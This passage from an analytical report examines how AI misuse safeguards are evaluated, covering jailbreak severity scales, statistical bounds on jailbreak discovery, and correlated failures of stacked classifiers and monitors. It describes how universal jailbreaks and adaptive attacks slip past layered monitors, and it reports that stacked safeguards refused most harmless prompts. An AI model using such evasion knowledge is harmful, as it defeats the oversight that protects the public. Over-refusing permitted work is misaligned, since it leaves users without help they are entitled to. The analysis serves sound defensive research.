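Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon had tried it only on certain code. Other models could also find the flaws Amazon found there, but the same prompts might have uncovered flaws in other code that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic also wanted the controls lifted, so it had an interest in the result.

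Officials had less information on 12 June than Anthropic had two weeks later. They knew that somebody had bypassed the safeguards within days of release, and that the model underneath was, by Anthropic's own account, better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If *p* is the chance that the technique gives access to those abilities, *H* the harm that attackers could then do before a fix, and *C* the cost of a suspension, suspending the model is worthwhile when:

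p × H > C

With a 5% chance, the harm would have to be more than 20 times the cost. This is plausible if the harm could include an attack on a power grid, and a suspension is easier to reverse than such an attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, and cites the Fable 5 suspension as an example. But the suspension only shows that officials were worried, which doesn't establish that the danger was real. Caution also doesn't justify every measure. The suspension cut off users who were defending their own systems, and a ban on foreign nationals alone would have left American attackers with access to the same bypass.

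### Scales for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware described the two systems as strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's (*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

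| What the scales rate | Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework, as described by Tom's Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | From 0 for nothing beyond existing tools to 3 for abilities close to those of a model without safeguards |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | From 0 for one action or target to 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
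| Ease of use | How much effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | From 0 for constant expert guidance to 3 for an automated attack that a novice can start |
| Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | From 0 for heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure to 3 for a technique that anyone can look up |

Anthropic's draft adds the four scores to get an initial level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point stood for a factor of three, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another on capability gain and one point lower on discovery would be three times as serious (3² ÷ 3).

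If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could still score points for being easy and well known. The draft also lowers the capability gain score when a jailbreak produces many wrong outputs that only an expert could tell from the right ones, so the score reflects usability as well as comparison with other tools.

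Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix. This rule makes sense when a score is based on a few known outputs, since further use of the jailbreak may produce worse ones.

If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique would have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0, however easy it was to use. Anthropic's scale therefore supports Anthropic's position in the dispute. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

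Capability gain is also the most important score in the Forum's framework. As Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero means that the jailbroken model is no better than other tools, while a three means that it is about as capable as the same model without safeguards. These are different comparisons, so if the model is no better than other tools even without safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocks it completely fits both descriptions. The final version of the framework should specify which comparison takes priority.

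The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what the model can access. The same jailbreak can do more damage in an assistant that can open customer records than in a chatbot that can only write text. Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, according to Business Standard.

### How a rating changes when the model does not

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have scored highly for capability gain, because an attacker could have exploited the flaw in many systems whose owners did not know about it.

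If somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model behaved identically in both cases, but the baseline (what attackers can do without the jailbreak) has changed.

Some rating systems don't use a baseline. The bug bounty programme 0DIN scores a jailbreak out of ten from the shares of vendors, models and subjects it works on and the quality of its output, which it calls fidelity:

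Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives an example score of 6.95 for a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity. The formula would give both Log4Shell jailbreaks the same score if they matched on these four measures.

The same change can make a jailbreak more serious under one approach and less serious under the other. If a technique starts to work on every company's models, its 0DIN score rises. But each company can then point out that attackers could get the same help from its competitors, which lowers the capability gain on Anthropic's scale.

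### The objection to a moving baseline

Log4Shell is an easy case because defenders also gained from the new tools. System owners could use a scanner that finds the flaw to learn what to fix. When a developer releases a capable AI model with weak safeguards, attackers may gain much more than defenders. Yet the release raises the baseline as those tools did, and makes jailbreaks of better-guarded models look less serious. Tom's Hardware lists models with fewer safeguards among the alternatives that can lower a jailbreak's rating under the Forum's framework.

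The baseline also affects what developers choose to block. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse to find software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It considers finding and fixing a flaw beneficial if many other models can also find it. As competitors' models improve, the set of flaws that Fable 5 should refuse to look for shrinks, unless Fable 5 improves as well.

Critics can object that this lets every company excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to everyone else's. Suppose attackers can jailbreak any of three equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a certain attack is 5%, compared with 1% if no model were available to them. Fixing one model leaves the chance at 5%, because attackers can use the other two. Each company can truthfully report that its model's jailbreak adds no risk, although fixing all three models would lower the chance by four percentage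 points.

The wide gap between models on FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that attackers do have this choice. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next. However, a weaker model is a full substitute only if it can do the same work. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a jailbroken top model may do some tasks better than any weaker alternative, and in that case jailbreaking it still gives the attacker a capability gain.

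Defenders of the moving baseline reply that a measure of added risk has to take into account the tools that already exist. If attackers already have an equivalent tool, blocking one model doesn't stop them, and a rating that left this out would overstate what the block achieves. Such a rating could also lead a company to suspend a useful model, or to refuse ordinary defensive work, without making anyone safer.

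This reply is correct about a single company's decision, but it doesn't answer the objection about all the companies together. Answering that requires a baseline that doesn't rise with each weakly guarded release. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report used one, defining harm relative to a world in which attackers had only the sorts of tools available in 2023. But as a fixed baseline ages, more and more of the harm measured against it comes from abilities that attackers could now get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described this "baselining challenge" as an open question.

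Developers could report capability gain against both baselines. In the example with three models, a company that compares its jailbreak with the tools available today would report no added risk, which is the right figure for estimating what its own fix would achieve. If it compares the jailbreak with the world before any of the three models existed, it would report four percentage points, the figure a regulator needs to decide whether to require safeguards from all of them.

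## Estimating the chance of circumvention from limited tests

A failed search for jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exists, so a developer has to estimate how likely it is that somebody will find one. The "chance of circumvention" can mean any of these:

- the chance that a single attempt succeeds
- the chance that one attacker succeeds within a budget of attempts, hours or money
- the chance that anyone finds a working method within a period, such as the first year after release

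Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If 50 such attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%.

Test reports usually estimate the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, but showing that safeguards reduce misuse risk requires the chance that a given attacker succeeds or that any attacker does. The chance per attacker matters if the threat is a novice working alone with limited time and money, but the chance that anyone succeeds matters more if attackers share jailbreaks. To calculate either from the chance per attempt, a developer has to know what testing the model doesn't measure: how many attempts attackers would make, how many attackers there are, and how much they learn from their failures and from each other.

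### What zero successes can establish

Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a test with no successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%.

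A success rate below the limit can still be far too high. If the true rate is 0.1%, testers have a 37% chance of seeing no successes in 1,000 attempts, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success, 58 times as many as the attacker makes.

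Testers also rarely have 1,000 independent attempts. They might try each of 20 attack methods on 50 requests, and a classifier that catches a method once may catch it nearly every time. In that case the test is closer to 20 independent attempts than 1,000, and the upper limit on the share of methods that work is about 14%. Grading errors also raise the limit. If graders miss 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, the limit for 1,000 independent attempts rises from 0.3% to about 0.39%.

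### How FAR.AI calculates its lower bound on cost

Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to put a price on a search that found nothing. Their lower bound of $14,200 comes from the full version of their formula for the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × N/W × R

Here c is the average price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick first test, and N is the number of candidates. W is the number of candidates expected to pass both the quick test and the full one, and R is a correction for jailbreaks that resemble each other.

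To calculate W, Timm and colleagues use the share of requests on which each candidate worked to compute its chance of passing the quick test and its chance of working on at least 78 of 103 requests in the full test. They chose 103 requests because that is enough to distinguish a candidate that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger. For the full test, they also adjust the success rates so that 50% or below becomes 0% and anything above 90% becomes 100%. They multiply the two chances to get each candidate's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. If W is 10 and there are 1,000 candidates, an attacker who tries them in random order will go through about 100 before one passes.

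The correction R depends on how many components the successful candidates share. For ten equally good candidates, R is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if every pair overlaps by half, and 10 if they are all identical. The formula assumes an attacker who draws at random from the pool, and the correction doesn't fit that attacker, who will reach a working candidate just as quickly whether the ten are identical or unrelated. It makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with different tools, who might lack the one trick that works.

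When no candidate works, W is close to zero and the cost approaches infinity. Timm and colleagues then replace W with 3, because finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 candidates is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three per 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would try about 334 candidates on average. The researchers report the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found no universal jailbreak, so the figure doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure.

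They describe the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in every 1,000 candidates work, someone who tries them at random has a 26% chance of finding one that works among the first 100, which would cost about $4,250 to try.

### Attacks outside the sample

The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that FAR.AI sampled. If its 1,000 random candidates were representative of the more than 100 million possible combinations, up to 0.3% of those combinations, or about 300,000, could be universal jailbreaks.

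Real attackers also learn from a system's responses and can invent a technique that isn't in the toolkit. The random sample contains no direct evidence about a new technique, because it was drawn only from the toolkit. Testing a million more combinations would tighten the bound on the known ones without providing that evidence.

A good result provides some indirect evidence about how safeguards would handle a new technique, because safeguards that resist many unrelated techniques probably have general strengths that would help against it. How much they would help is a matter of judgement and can't be calculated with the rule of three.

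### Forecasting rare failures

Even if users behave exactly as they did in the test, the test can miss rare failures because a released system receives far more requests than testers can try. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), on OpenAI's deployment simulation, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

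One response is to measure how close each test query came to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert them to the scale −log(−log p). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, the highest results on this scale should often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues extend that line to the number of queries expected after release.

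For example, suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have a chance of about 1.7%, compared with about 0.01% for the riskiest in a test of 1,000.

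Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

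These are good results for such a difficult problem, but a developer couldn't safely rely on one forecast. The average error across the settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

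The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers might adapt.

### Work on these forecasts in 2026

Estimating the chance of harmful answers directly, instead of using a single harmful sentence, would fix one weakness of the method. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal signals. They collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's chance of giving a harmful answer is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. The technique can estimate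 chances this small from about 500 answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could greatly alter the estimate. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings of the same request.

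They then used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst result in the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easy test because the paraphrases came from only 309 requests and were split at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas a released model may receive millions of times as many queries as a test includes.

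In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the method a harder test. They applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the top test scores usually makes the forecast too high. A line that bends beyond the range of the test can make it too high or too low. The forecast will be too low if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test missed. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release will contain about 100. No method can predict the effect of such prompts from common ones that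 carry little information about them. Unfamiliar jailbreaks are prompts of this kind, so the forecasts are least reliable for the attacks that developers most need to forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training set has to contain the rare kinds of prompt, so the improvement may not extend to an attack nobody has thought of.

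Small samples can also produce false patterns. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured how quickly very toxic responses become rarer as the toxicity score rises. With 2,000 prompts, a model and a slightly altered copy of it appeared to differ greatly, and a standard check found nothing wrong with the fitted curves. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. Zhou didn't test the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but the result is a reason for caution about any curve fitted to a few extreme values.

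Every such estimate also depends on which prompts the researchers sample. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break rare behaviour into more likely stages, so that a one-in-1,000 event becomes three successive one-in-ten steps. They applied this method to excessively long or repetitive answers rather than jailbreaks, and their estimates varied substantially with how they generated prompts. They advise against treating the results as rates in real use.

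Other researchers forecast the effect of more tries instead of more queries. In general, they have found that an attacker's success rate grows predictably with the number of tries, at least within the ranges tested. The method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the results of n tries per request to predict the success rate after N:

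Predicted rate = 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. If 40% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries each and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. Predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. But α is specific to the attack method, model, grader and set of requests, so the prediction no longer applies if an attacker switches to a better method.

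### Expert judgement, past discoveries and bounties

Sampling can't cover a technique that nobody has tried, so developers also need less formal evidence, such as expert estimates of how likely a successful attack is. Clymer and colleagues would use expert judgement to account for ways around bans and identity checks that a red team can't legally test. This assumes that the experts understand what real attackers can do and don't all make the same mistake. Their estimates are hard to check because successful attackers may stay silent.

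Expert judgement also affects how much a developer should conclude from a test. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that the safeguards have a weakness a skilled attacker could find within a month. A red team that would find such a weakness 80% of the time then searches and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the weakness exists falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

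If the experts' initial estimate had been 90%, the same test would have lowered it to 64%. The red team's 80% detection rate is also a judgement, and it can easily be too high. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme, for instance, missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the same version of the company's classifiers.

A developer can also use the dates of past discoveries to forecast the chance that anyone succeeds within a given period. If nobody has found a universal jailbreak in six months, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5 discoveries a month, or up to a 39% chance of at least one in the next month. The calculation assumes that discoveries occur at a steady rate and that the developer hears about them. The rate could rise if a more capable model attracts more attackers or somebody publishes a new technique. Clymer and colleagues have their developer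 forecast risk a month ahead because it allows itself a month to respond.

Bounties, which are rewards for reported jailbreaks, can attract far more people than a red team. One valid report proves that the safeguards can be circumvented, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A bounty that produces no reports is reassuring only if many skilled people tried and would have reported a success. Someone who finds a jailbreak may not report it if a criminal buyer would pay more for it than the developer. Developers should therefore publish the number of active participants, the hours they spent and the size of the reward along with the number of reports.

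Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer also watches black markets, and buys jailbreaks there if the price falls below what a novice might conceivably pay. The price is useful because it measures what an attacker must spend to obtain a jailbreak, which may be much less than the cost of finding one. This assumes that the developer can see the market and that sellers offer working jailbreaks. The novice in their threat model has less than $30,000, so could not buy a jailbreak priced at $50,000, but could still use it if somebody posted it for free.

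## Whether the protection of several safeguards multiplies

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that if layers of safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two safeguards that each let through 5% of attacks would then together let through 0.25%. Independence is a demanding condition, because an attack that has beaten one safeguard must be no more likely than any other attack to beat the next.

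### Two layers with correlated failures

If two layers have the same miss rate p, the share of attacks that get past both is:

Joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both layers always miss the same attacks. With p = 5%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that get past both layers | Of the attacks that beat one layer, share that also beat the other |
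|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the failures of two layers nearly triples the number of attacks that get through both, compared with independent layers. But at a correlation of 0.5, a second layer still stops almost half of the attacks that the first one misses.

The gap between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they do so 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The paper is about aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse safeguards.

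OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are close to the 5% example. Without outside classifiers, the model gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology prompts, and the monitoring system around it missed 5.2% of the biology cases in a separate test. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 0.3%, but a correlation of 0.5 between the failures would raise it to 2.9%. The actual combined rate can't be calculated from these two rates, because the tests used different prompts and neither measured the correlation.

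Multiplying miss rates also requires that each layer can block an attack by itself. GPT-5.6's monitoring system, like ChatGPT agent's, doesn't meet this condition because a fast classifier decides what a slower reasoning model will check. An attack gets through if either one misses it. If each missed 5% of attacks independently, the pair would miss 9.75%, not the 0.25% that multiplying gives. This arrangement saves computing power and avoids some over-refusal, but it doesn't catch more attacks than the slower model would catch alone.

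### Why layers fail together

Many safeguards are themselves language models, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

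Better classifiers may therefore add less protection than their individual scores suggest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that more accurate AI judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. If a developer cuts the miss rate of both its classifiers from 10% to 5%, but the correlation between their misses rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the joint miss rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.6%.

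Attackers also look for prompts that every layer misses. Even if two layers are independent and only one prompt in 400 gets past both, an attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they use different signals. Cunningham and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations seem to pick up different information from classifiers reading the text. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, combining the two could work better than using either alone. An account's history is another signal, since disguising a new request doesn't erase earlier suspicious ones. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 to refuse biological misuse separately from training its classifiers, to "decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible, but the company gives no measure of how well it worked.

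Its monitoring results suggest that checking both the prompt and the response provides less independence than one might hope:

| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the response | Caught overall | Overall, if the misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column assumes that "overall" means the monitor flagged the prompt, the response or both, and that all the rates cover the same cases. If so, the correlation between misses was about 0.4 in biology and 0.8 in cybersecurity.

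### A test with rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured how often safeguards fail together. The safeguards controlled whether an AI agent could carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang tested them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

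Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions together missed 5.2%, whereas they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent. The rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent errors. Yang found no reliable benefit from using judges from different companies, so the kind of check seems to have mattered more than which company made it.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much protection it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

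These results don't establish that the rules and judges fail independently, because the sample was too small and nobody was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions from areas they weren't designed for.

One judge often referred actions to a human instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure applies only if someone will review the referred actions and stop the harmful ones.

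### The study of seven safeguards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards against attackers that adapted to them. They applied the safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small model with published weights, and repeated the study with Llama 2. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, two classifiers that read internal activations, and a filter for improbable text. For each safeguard, they ran an automated attack three separate times to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

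Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability by request:** whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard.
- **Shared failure by prompt:** whether one prompt gets past both. This is the correlation that belongs in the formula above.
- **Success against the assembled system:** how often an attacker succeeds when all the safeguards are running together.

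A fluent prompt might get past the filter for improbable text but not the guard model, while a different prompt for the same request might get past the guard model but not the filter. Each safeguard is then vulnerable on that request, but neither prompt would get past both.

For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlation by request ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, so the results don't establish that similarities between the safeguards caused the shared failures. Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates would still underestimate how often they fail together, because they tend to fail on the same easy requests.

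The correlation by prompt can also be misleading. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them and both passed on the model's own answers.

#### Block rates and attack success

A safeguard can block many attacks without preventing much harm. On Llama 2, one of the classifiers reading internal activations blocked the attack on 48 of the 100 requests, but without safeguards the attack had succeeded on only one of those 48. Multiplying the attack's success rate by this classifier's block rate would still count about half of the successful attacks as stopped.

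An attack that a filter doesn't block can still fail. The filter for improbable text blocked none of the plain harmful requests to Vicuna, but only 7% of them produced a harmful answer.

The grader in this study was a language model, and it refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them from successful attacks. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence except the guard model, which had no such cases. It would also have raised the correlation between runs without safeguards from 0.62 to 0.69.

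#### The assembled system

The guard model stopped so many attacks that it hid the effect of the other safeguards, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six without it. Multiplying the six separate success rates gives a far more optimistic result than attacking the system:

| How the figure is obtained | Attack success on Vicuna |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | About 14% |
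| Counting requests that got past each of the six separately | 47.3% |
| Attacking all six together | 57.3% |
| Attacking only the strongest of the six | 64.7% |
| Attacking the model with no safeguards | 74% |

Much of the error in the 14% figure comes from counting the model's own resistance six times. The attack failed on 26% of requests even without safeguards, so its measured success rate against a safeguard that does nothing would be 74%. Multiplying six such rates gives 16%, which would suggest strong protection even though none of the six safeguards had any effect. Any developer who tests each safeguard around the same model and multiplies the attack success rates will make this mistake.

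Testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests that got past all of them avoids the mistake, but the resulting estimate was still 10 points too optimistic. Safeguards can change each other's behaviour when they run together, for example when one alters the prompt that a later one receives.

Errors on harmless requests also accumulated. When the safeguards were applied one at a time, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. All seven together refused 83%. The combined system let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, so the other six safeguards made little measurable difference to security.

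The share of requests that got past the guard model depended on the attack. It was originally 3%, but rose to 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to rewrite the requests, although they tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts this way. Multiplying by 3% would therefore understate the risk from such an attacker about sixfold.

The study is good evidence against multiplying separate test results, but it doesn't supply a correlation for GPT-5.6 or Claude, because it tested small, old models and every attack was a single message. A correlation is also hard to estimate for strong safeguards because they rarely fail.

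### Barriers along a chain of steps

The layers discussed so far all check the same request or action. An attacker may also need help with many different steps, and could fail at each one. OpenAI relies on this for GPT-5.6, whose safeguards are meant to put barriers throughout the steps that lead to severe harm.

The chance of completing the chain is:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

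This is always true, but replacing these conditional chances with the average chance of success at each step is valid only if success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. That condition roughly holds if every step needs a new jailbreak, what the attacker learns from one doesn't help with the next, and a failure ends the attempt.

A universal jailbreak breaks the assumption that the steps are independent, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' imagined project. Suppose 10% of attackers have a jailbreak that works at all ten steps of a chain, and the other 90% have an independent 50% chance at each step. The average chance of success at a step is 55%, and multiplying that across ten steps gives 0.25%. But everyone with the universal jailbreak completes the chain, so the true figure is about 10.1%, or 40 times as high. The number of steps hardly matters to these attackers,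 because the same jailbreak works at every one.

In the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, some universal jailbreaks let the model complete long hacking tasks. Against that team, the live checks on successive turns gave protection closer to that of one check than of hundreds of independent ones.

Long tasks can still help the defender if a jailbreak works unreliably. Before further fixes, blocking cut the success rate of OpenAI's best universal jailbreak on hacking tasks from 83% to 10%, preventing about 88% of the successes. If each task took 100 calls to outside tools, an independent 2% chance of detection at each call would be enough to produce this result. But the same result could arise if the jailbreak always escaped detection on a few tasks and never did on the rest. In that case, making those few tasks longer would not increase the attacker's risk of detection.

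Some barriers remain after a universal jailbreak because they don't depend on the model's output. An attacker may still need materials, money or laboratory skill, and may have to pass an identity check. Account monitoring is a less certain barrier, because if it relies on a model to review the same conversations, a jailbreak that evades the live monitor might evade that model too.

A developer should therefore group barriers by what would defeat them, and multiply only between groups that are reasonably independent. In the ten-step example, suppose seven steps require help from the model, three require physical work, and each step has a 50% chance of success. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each of the seven model steps has about a 0.1% chance of finishing all ten. A universal jailbreak removes all seven model barriers and raises that chance to 12.5%.

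## From evasion cost to an estimate of risk

Safeguards can reduce misuse by using up attackers' time, even when they don't stop anyone outright. How much they reduce it depends on how long evasion takes, how long attackers are willing to work, and how much the model would help them once they got past the safeguards. A red-team test measures only how long evasion takes.

### Five principles for safeguard evaluation

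In February 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute set out how a developer should get from safeguard tests to a decision about release. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards that should achieve it.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, for example from red teams, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should produce or check some of it.
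4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

Stating the requirement before testing makes it harder for a developer to pick one that the results already meet. But the fifth step doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. If a red team needs 40 hours to get ten answers, that might be reassuring for one kind of attack and alarming for another. In a later post, the AI Security Institute offered the safety case that its staff wrote with Clymer and colleagues in May 2025 as one way to settle such questions.

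### From red-team hours to a curve

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose experts write a set of harmful requests covering each step toward a particular harm. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.

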